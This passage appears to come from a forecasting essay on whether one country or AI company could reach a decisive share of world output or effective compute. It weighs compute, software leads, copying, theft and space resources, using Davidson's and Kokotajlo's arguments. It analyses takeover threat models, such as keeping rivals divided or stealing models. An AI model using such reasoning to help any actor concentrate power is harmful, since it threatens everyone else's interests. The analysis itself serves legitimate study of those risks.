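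A second difficulty for the argument is that no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML's machines, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to make them before it could produce more of the most advanced chips. Davidson replies that a country might accept the output lost by ending trade if growth were fast enough to make up for it within weeks, or reduce its trade gradually so that its output never fell. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third, and the leader keeps its majority.

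This reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If the leader starts with 60% and its output falls by two thirds while the others' falls by one third, the leader's share drops to 43%, and the equation predicts that the others will then outgrow it. A leader with 60% loses its majority whenever the fraction of output it keeps is less than two thirds of the fraction its rivals keep. The country that leads in AI could easily be the more vulnerable side, because it depends most on advanced chips.

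Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection, because followers can imitate what the leader has to discover. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of an AI system they rent, and they can take apart any robot they buy.

To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad. Those sales would be very valuable, because AI would need factories, workers and raw materials to make physical goods, and most of these are outside any one country. Davidson therefore expects a country to block copying only if it makes a large, well-coordinated effort. Such an effort might happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their restrictions on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries behind.

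Kokotajlo thinks Forethought overestimates how easily others could copy the leader. If the leader's progress were a hundred times as fast as normal, human engineers would still need months or years to understand its products, which would be obsolete by then. A six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary progress. Davidson replied that the imitators would have AI too, and that copying from a working example should speed up at least as much as inventing from nothing. But he accepted that an AI system six months behind could be far too weak to keep up during a very rapid takeoff.

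The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether followers would have AI nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo gave the example of Israel being six months ahead in AI with 5% of the world's compute, but conceded that this lead wouldn't be enough against the United States, which would have more than ten times as much compute and would catch up quickly. So even in Kokotajlo's view, a lead of months can't fully replace a large share of compute.

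A last objection applies only to coalitions. If 51 equal partners out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer not to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. This is less of a concern for a single company, since its owners control all of it from the start.

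### Could one company reach half?

Davidson argues that a single company could outgrow the world, starting from a monopoly on frontier AI that would give it nearly all mental work. The company would also have to acquire more physical capital (machines, buildings and equipment) than everyone else combined before a rival caught up.

The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, according to Forethought, which multiplies a world output of about $100 trillion by four. A company can't buy half of that, even at $1 trillion a year. It would need machines that build more machines. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of such capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends with:

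$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

That is more than the rest of the world would have if it hardly grew in the meantime. Davidson at first thought such fast doubling unlikely, because he estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI arrives. At that rate, nine doublings would take about nine years.

A commenter pointed out that the doubling time could start out longer than a month. If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the capital, an initial doubling time of 2.4 months is enough to pass $400 trillion in nine months. Davidson also came to think the clock should start later, once AI had stopped improving rapidly through software alone. The company would then have much better AI and more time to experiment with robots. In Davidson's revised version, the most plausible path is a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and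 a doubling time that starts at about one month and keeps getting shorter.

The last condition is essential. If the doubling time stayed at one month, $250 billion would become $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of the world's existing capital. If growth sped up as the commenter assumed, the company would pass $400 trillion in about four months. Small differences in how quickly robots learn to build robots therefore determine whether the company's share is negligible or a majority.

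Davidson would still bet against the company. Established firms have knowledge that would take the company months to rediscover, so ASML and others could demand a large part of the gains or wait for a second AI developer to appear. Governments could tax production in their own countries, and they would have strong security reasons to stop a company from building an industry larger than theirs. But a company is better coordinated than a country and can more easily refuse sales that would help its competitors. It might also need less than half of the world's physical capital if its AI used that capital much more productively than anyone else could.

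An actor with a temporary majority of world output could make it permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an actor that claimed the rest would control almost all the energy in the solar system. Davidson isn't sure whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of these resources or nearly all of them. Even a proportional division would preserve a lead that might otherwise disappear once technology reached its limits and other countries caught up.

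### Why the trend may matter more than the level

A share is easier to project if we convert it into odds, which are the share divided by what is left. A share of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, and a share of 50% has odds of 1 to 1. Let d be the difference between the actor's yearly growth and everyone else's, with both measured as natural logarithms. If d stays constant, the odds after t years are:

s/(1 − s) = starting odds × e^(dt)

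An actor that starts with a 10% share therefore reaches 50% after (ln 9)/d years. If its compute quadruples every year while everyone else's triples, d is ln(4/3), or 0.29, and it needs 7.6 years. If its compute instead grows thirtyfold a year, it needs just under one year.

| Starting share | Years to one half: 5% growth against 3% | 4-fold against 3-fold | 6-fold against 3-fold | 30-fold against 3-fold |
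|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 239 | 16.0 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 114 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 57 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 21 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

An actor that starts with a 1% share and has the fastest growth in the table reaches 50% sooner than an actor that starts with 25% and whose compute grows 4-fold while everyone else's grows 3-fold. An actor's share takes exactly as long to rise from 50% to 90% as from 10% to 50%, so the pace does not change abruptly when the share passes 50%.

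A cut-off meant to give a year's warning before an actor has more than everyone else combined should be lower when the actor's growth advantage is larger. If everyone else grows 3-fold a year, the cut-off should be 43% for an actor growing 4-fold, 33% for one growing 6-fold, and 9% for one growing 30-fold. OpenAI's share of compute was already above 9% at the end of 2025, but its growth advantage was far smaller than in the 30-fold case.

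However, trends are poor guides when extended too far, because very fast growth can slow quickly, as Anthropic's revenue growth did in 2026. A growth advantage is evidence of a local takeoff only if there is some reason for it to last.

Sytsma builds this condition into the definition of a decisive economic advantage, which is a situation in which feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until the follower can no longer restore the balance. No particular share is part of the definition. In the simplest version of the model, two gaps between the leader and the follower affect each other. One is in the quality of their AI, and the other is in how widely they use it:

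yearly change in quality gap = −a × quality gap + β × use gap

yearly change in use gap = ρ × quality gap − b × use gap

The rates a and b measure how quickly each gap would close by itself, for example through copying. The parameter β measures how much a developer learns from wide use of its AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in the AI increase its use. If a and b are positive, an initial lead grows when βρ is greater than ab and disappears when βρ is smaller.

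Suppose a and b are both 0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years without feedback. If β and ρ are both 0.1, an equal lead in quality and use halves every seven years. If both are 0.3, the same lead doubles every seven years. Two leaders with the same share today could therefore be heading for opposite outcomes. A leader whose AI improves itself could pull away even without wide use, because its quality gap would grow.

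Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for these and other quantities, including the supply of hardware. The leader's advantage was self-reinforcing in about four fifths of them. That fraction depends on the ranges Sytsma chose for quantities nobody has measured, so it isn't a probability. The results are more useful for comparing the gap's trend with its size. In simulations where the gap was widening but never reached 100-fold, the leader had on average only about 30% more income than the follower after 20 years. That would be 57% of their combined income, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary lead.

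The simulations also show the danger of waiting for a large share before acting. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower tried to slow the leader down once the leader had five times the follower's income, or 83% of the total. The strongest measures, which limited both the leader's research and its supply of hardware, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases where AI did not improve itself, but in only 12% of the cases where it did. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. The actors in this model are blocs of countries, but the reason for acting early applies to companies too, since a self-reinforcing gap is easier to close while it is small.

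### A share of what?

An actor with a small share of the world's wealth may still be able to dominate if it leads in a key task or controls a key resource. In Hanson's description of foom, the AI has to surpass the rest of the world in at least one key task, such as innovation or theft. An AI that was better at innovation than everyone else combined could start with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth and grow from there. An actor that could steal wealth faster than the world produced it would not need to produce much itself. In the discussion led by Katja Grace, one reader argued that "if the pond is chosen correctly, the fish needn't be that big", and that control of the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough.

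Christiano was sceptical about theft and conquest. The actor would have to be better at stealing than the rest of the world was at protecting itself, and AI seemed to him better suited to productive work than to war.

The reader answered with the example of the Italian mafia, which runs legitimate businesses, controls part of the police, and breaks up cooperation among the rest. Breaking up cooperation is especially relevant to Davidson's argument, because one half is the cut-off only if the others can form a trading bloc. An actor with 25% that kept its rivals divided would be like the largest economy in a world without trade, and could outgrow them.

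A large share of the wrong thing, such as ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, may not help an actor pull ahead. Even a majority of all AI labour might not be enough. Grace notes that all the copies of one AI program could be more capable than the rest of humanity without having a decisive strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies. If a developer's model did 60% of the world's AI work but customers ran most of the copies on their own computers for their own purposes, the developer might be able to direct only a few per cent of that work towards a single goal.

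## How do the measures disagree, and can one be converted into another?

Different companies lead on different measures. Google owns the most AI chips, OpenAI used the most at the last count, Anthropic has the highest revenue, and Anthropic and OpenAI are tied for the top capability score. We can convert a lead in months into a share of compute, but the result depends on how fast AI software improves. Plausible estimates range from twofold to fiftyfold a year.

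| Measure | Leader | Date | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips owned | Google, about 25% of the world total | End of 2025 | Each of the others has less |
| AI chips used | OpenAI, about 11% of those in operation | December 2025 | Google DeepMind, about 10% |
| AI copies running | Probably OpenAI, 11% to 28% | End of 2025 | Unknown |
| Tokens processed | Google, over 3.2 quadrillion a month | May 2026 | No comparable figure |
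| Users | OpenAI, 1.2 billion | September 2026 | Google's Gemini app, 1 billion |
| Capability (ECI) | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied | November 2026 | |
| Revenue | Anthropic, $17.0 billion in a quarter | Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI, $10.0 billion |
| Independence | Google, which designs and owns its main chips | Late 2026 | |

The measures disagree partly because their data come from different dates. The chip figures are almost a year old, and the ranking may have changed because Anthropic's spending on compute was growing faster than OpenAI's (You). The revenue ranking did change during 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined revenue run rate at $30 billion at the start of the year, of which Anthropic had $9 billion. Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI had a little over $40 billion in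 late August.

How models rank also depends on the test. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, at 55 on its index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. On the ECI that month, Astra tied with Opus 5.5 for first place.

### Meta and DeepSeek

Newer data would not remove all of the disagreement, because companies differ greatly in how well they turn chips into capable models. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic, yet by February 2026 its best public model was almost 20 months behind the trend. About half of that lag was already there when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and the rest built up afterwards. Meta probably lacked the methods to make good use of its chips, at least until its new lab nearly caught up in April 2026.

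DeepSeek, by contrast, was less than two months behind the trend in January 2025, although it reported training the base model for its R1 system on only 2,048 Nvidia chips. OpenAI was then using the equivalent of roughly 400,000 to 500,000. These numbers exaggerate the gap, because DeepSeek's covers one training run and OpenAI's covers everything it did, but OpenAI clearly had far more computing power.

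Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers two explanations. Software improves so quickly that repeating an achievement a few months later takes less compute, and DeepSeek may have trained its model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation). In an early demonstration of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the compute. Distillation probably matters more here, because DeepSeek's R1 appeared only about four months after the first version of OpenAI's o1. Even if software becomes ten times as efficient each year, four months of progress would only cut the compute needed by about half.

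Distillation lets a follower cheaply match a more capable model, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't let the follower surpass that model. DeepSeek's later record fits this, since it was almost ten months behind on the ECI by March 2026.

### From months to a share

Suppose an actor has a share s of the world's AI chips, and its software is L months ahead of everyone else's. If software efficiency grows by a factor A each year, one of the actor's chips does as much as m of the others', where:

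m = A^(L/12)

The actor's share of effective compute is then:

ms / (ms + 1 − s)

For an actor with OpenAI's 11% of the chips, the formula gives these shares.

| Yearly software progress (A) | 2-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | Lead needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 18% | 27% | 23 months |
| 10 | 15% | 28% | 55% | 11 months |
| 30 | 18% | 40% | 79% | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 28% | 80% | 99% | 4 months |

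The result is only as good as its assumptions, and the least realistic is that every rival is equally far behind. If the rivals have shares s₁, s₂ and so on, and lags L₁, L₂ and so on, the actor's share is:

s / (s + s₁A^(−L₁/12) + s₂A^(−L₂/12) + …)

If one rival with 10% of the chips has software as good as the actor's and everyone else is six months behind, the actor's share at A = 1,000 is 47% instead of 80%. The share cannot exceed 52%, however large A is, because the rival has 10 chips for every 11 of the actor's.

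OpenAI had the top ECI score in mid-March 2026, with Google 0.9 months behind and Anthropic 2.1. Everyone else could use open-weight models, which were about four months behind on average. In this version, combining these lags with each company's compute from December 2025 gives OpenAI 19% of the world's effective compute if A is 10, 13% if A is 2, and 26% if A is 50.

These lags don't measure software alone, however. Scores also rise because developers train with more chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If OpenAI scored higher partly because it trained with more chips, the calculation counts those chips twice, once in s and once in m. If two developers train with equal compute, the simple formula instead understates the software gap. The follower's whole lag then comes from worse software,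 so with A = 10 a six-month lag corresponds to a software gap of (5 × 10)^(1/2), or about 7, while the simple formula gives 3.2.

Running a model also differs from training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year for leading models. After allowing for cheaper hardware and more competition, it attributes a fall of about threefold a year to better software. AI labour comes from running models, so at that rate a six-month lead would raise an 11% share of labour to only about 18%, at least for work that rivals' models can also do.

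### How fast does software improve?

Researchers estimate A by measuring how quickly the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. Some plot the least compute any model has used to reach each level over time. Others fit a statistical model of ability, compute and date, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* do. Both methods have little data to work with. For example, GPT-5 matched another company's model, Grok 4, about a month after Grok 4's release with about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that would imply progress of 244 million-fold a year.

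The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets the highest serious estimate by weighting the trends at several levels of ability.

| Estimate | Progress a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from a 2024 study | | 2–6× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2–40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
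| Epoch AI, overall guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, median of the trends | 16× | |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known figures of threefold to fourfold, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks because one of them, from *The Price of Progress*, is for running models rather than training them.

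MIRI's number measures how quickly followers can repeat what a leader has already done. It includes the effect of everything they learn from the leader, so it is the wrong value for A in a formula that assumes no copying. If anything, faster catch-up is a reason to expect shorter leads.

Most of the statistical estimates also assume that all developers have equally good software on a given date, which rules out the software lead we want to convert. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill has argued that this assumption alone could make one estimate of the growth rate wrong by a factor of nine.

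It is also unclear whether A is a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM, at different scales. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The trend implies a gain of over 20,000 times at 10²³ operations, though that is far beyond the scale of the experiments. If many improvements work like this, a leader with few chips gains less from its own discovery than a rival with many chips would, and the formula overstates that leader's share.

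Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the measured progress. Data is easier to copy than chips, and a rival can buy similar data from the same suppliers.

### Kokotajlo's argument about short leads

In the formula, m depends only on the lead multiplied by the logarithm of A. If progress becomes ten times as fast, so that A is raised to the tenth power, a tenth of the lead gives the same m. Kokotajlo (2019) used this relationship in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* to argue that one project might become able to take over the world even in a gradual takeoff.

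The argument starts from Christiano's remark that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at that faster pace, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

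Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people and institutions. He also thought the leading project could gain a decisive lead without inventing more than everyone else combined, since it could add its secrets to the public ideas. He put the chance of such a lead at 30% or more.

In his main example, he mistakenly equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equals 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

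Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows as research accelerates, but its lead in time stays the same. Similarly, two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, although the distance between them grows. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which also speeds up its rivals, its lead in ideas grows only slightly and its lead in time shrinks a lot.

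Faster progress makes a takeoff more local only if the leader keeps its lead in calendar time. In the table of shares, an actor with 11% of the chips and a six-month lead has 28% of effective compute when A is 10. Suppose progress becomes three times as fast, so that A is 1,000. If the lead stays at six months, the share rises to 80%. But if the leader has only the same stock of secret ideas as before, its rivals can work through them in two months, and the share stays at 28%.

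Kokotajlo therefore withdrew the original argument but kept a weaker claim. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage.

### Copying and the limits of compute

Davidson replies that followers will have AI to help them copy the leader, which would limit L. If rivals need three months to reproduce anything the leader does, L can be at most three months. With 11% of the chips and A = 1,000, the leader would then have at most 41% of effective compute. If better AI cut the copying time to one month, the limit would be 18%.

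Theft can suddenly erase a lead in AI models and methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says the American lead in AI is illusory if China can steal models or copy the methods behind them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI able to replace the best human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. In the formula, a complete theft sets m to 1 for the rival that steals, but the leader keeps its chips.

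Compute may also limit A. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, progress in algorithms follows investment in compute, so software cannot take off by itself. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and found that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the most important ones. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

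The size of this effect matters most. Economists describe it with the returns to research, r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far makes software 2^r times as efficient. Once AI does its own research, its progress can keep accelerating if r is above one and will slow down if r is below one. Published estimates fall on both sides of one. Epoch AI says many of them assume software improves only threefold a year, which makes r too low. They also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes r too high. The essay gives roughly a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI has automated the research. At that rate, an actor with 11% of the chips and a six-month lead would have 97% of effective compute.

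Models improved considerably in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is some evidence against a tight limit. Progress may already be speeding up. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If software progress doubled in speed from tenfold a year, A would now be 100, and an 11% actor with a six-month lead would have a 55% share. But nobody has shown such a lead. OpenAI drew level with Anthropic on the ECI in November, which suggests that the two companies are improving at about the same speed.

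### Three invented actors

We can also convert the other way, from compute into months. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. Speed rises roughly with the square root of compute because researchers can't divide all their work into parallel parts. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a report's forecast that this difficulty will persist even with millions of AI researchers. A developer working at 1.9 times its rival's speed gains about 0.9 months of lead every month.

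Three invented companies show how much the choice of measure can matter. Bulk owns and uses 30% of the world's chips, but its models are no better than anyone else's. Swift is six months ahead and uses 3% of the chips, rented in equal shares from six cloud companies. Tenant is also six months ahead and uses 20% of the chips, all rented from one supplier. Each company is in a separate world where its rivals' software is as good as one another's, and everyone uses the same fraction of their chips to serve customers. AI revenue totals $300 billion a year in each world and follows effective compute at A = 10.

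| Measure | Bulk | Swift | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Chips used | 30% | 3% | 20% |
| Copies and tokens, if chips are equally productive | 30% | 3% | 20% |
| Lead | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Effective compute, A = 10 | 30% | 9% | 44% |
| Effective compute, A = 1,000 | 30% | 49% | 89% |
| Revenue as a share of world output | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| Points added to the HHI for chips used | 900 | 9 | 400 |
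| Chips left if the largest supplier withdraws | 30% | 2.5% | 0% |

Swift would look unimportant on most measures. It adds almost nothing to the concentration index and has a trivial share of chips, tokens and output, yet it would have nearly half of the world's effective compute if software improved a thousandfold a year. At today's rate of software improvement it would have 9%, and it might not keep its lead. A rival with as many chips as Bulk would have ten times as many as Swift and, by Parrack's rule, would do research about 3.3 times as fast. It could close the six-month gap in about nine months. The rule applies to equally capable AI, so Swift's lead would last longer if its better models sped up its own research.

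Tenant looks strongest on effective compute at either rate, but it could lose all of that compute if its contract were broken. Its supplier may be the more important actor, even if it has never trained a model. Bulk's figures are the least striking in the table, but they are the only ones that neither faster software nor a broken contract would change.

### Which measure to trust first

The best argument for starting with compute is that a lead in it lasts. A lead in models disappears when a rival copies them, or if software reaches its limits and the others get there a few months later. The leader would still have its chips, and could use them to run more AI workers or to regain a lost lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument after DeepSeek's success, noting that the United States could still run about ten times as many AI workers as China. Parrack now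 estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China. At that ratio, if China used half its compute for research, the United States could match that amount and still have 17 times as much as China for everything else.

The case is weaker for a single company. The nine-to-one advantage belongs to a whole country, whose developers compete with one another, and Parrack's comparison of two individual developers uses a ratio of only 3.5 to one. A company's compute is also less permanent than a country's if the company rents it.

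One argument for looking at capability first is that Meta's chips did not make it a leader. Another is that a better model attracts the money to buy chips. Anthropic's compute bill grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to You, and its customers paid for much of that. There may also be tasks that no number of copies of a weaker model could do. These points matter more as A rises, because the same few months then represent a larger difference.

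The share of effective compute combines chips and months of software lead on one scale, so we don't have to choose between them. We can also calculate it a second time without the chips that a supplier could withdraw. We can also use it to convert a difference in compute into months of software lead. For example, OpenAI used 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI would need a software lead of 5.4 months to make up for that difference at A = 10, or 1.8 months at A = 1,000. Leads among the top developers now last about seven weeks, so at current rates of progress differences in compute usually matter more. The main weakness of this measure is that the choice of A can change the result from a minor share to a majority.

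To settle whether capability or compute is the better guide, we would need to know whether a developer can stay ahead with much less research compute than its closest rival. By Parrack's rule, a leader with a quarter of its rival's research compute works half as fast, so a six-month lead should vanish in about a year. Capability would be the better guide if such leads regularly lasted or grew, and compute would be if they vanished in about the time the rule implies. Developers don't publish their research compute, so outsiders can't yet make this comparison. The slowdown that Parrack discusses would provide another test, because it could involve a cap on the compute that American developers use for research. If their software kept improving at the old rate under such a cap, compute would not be limiting A.
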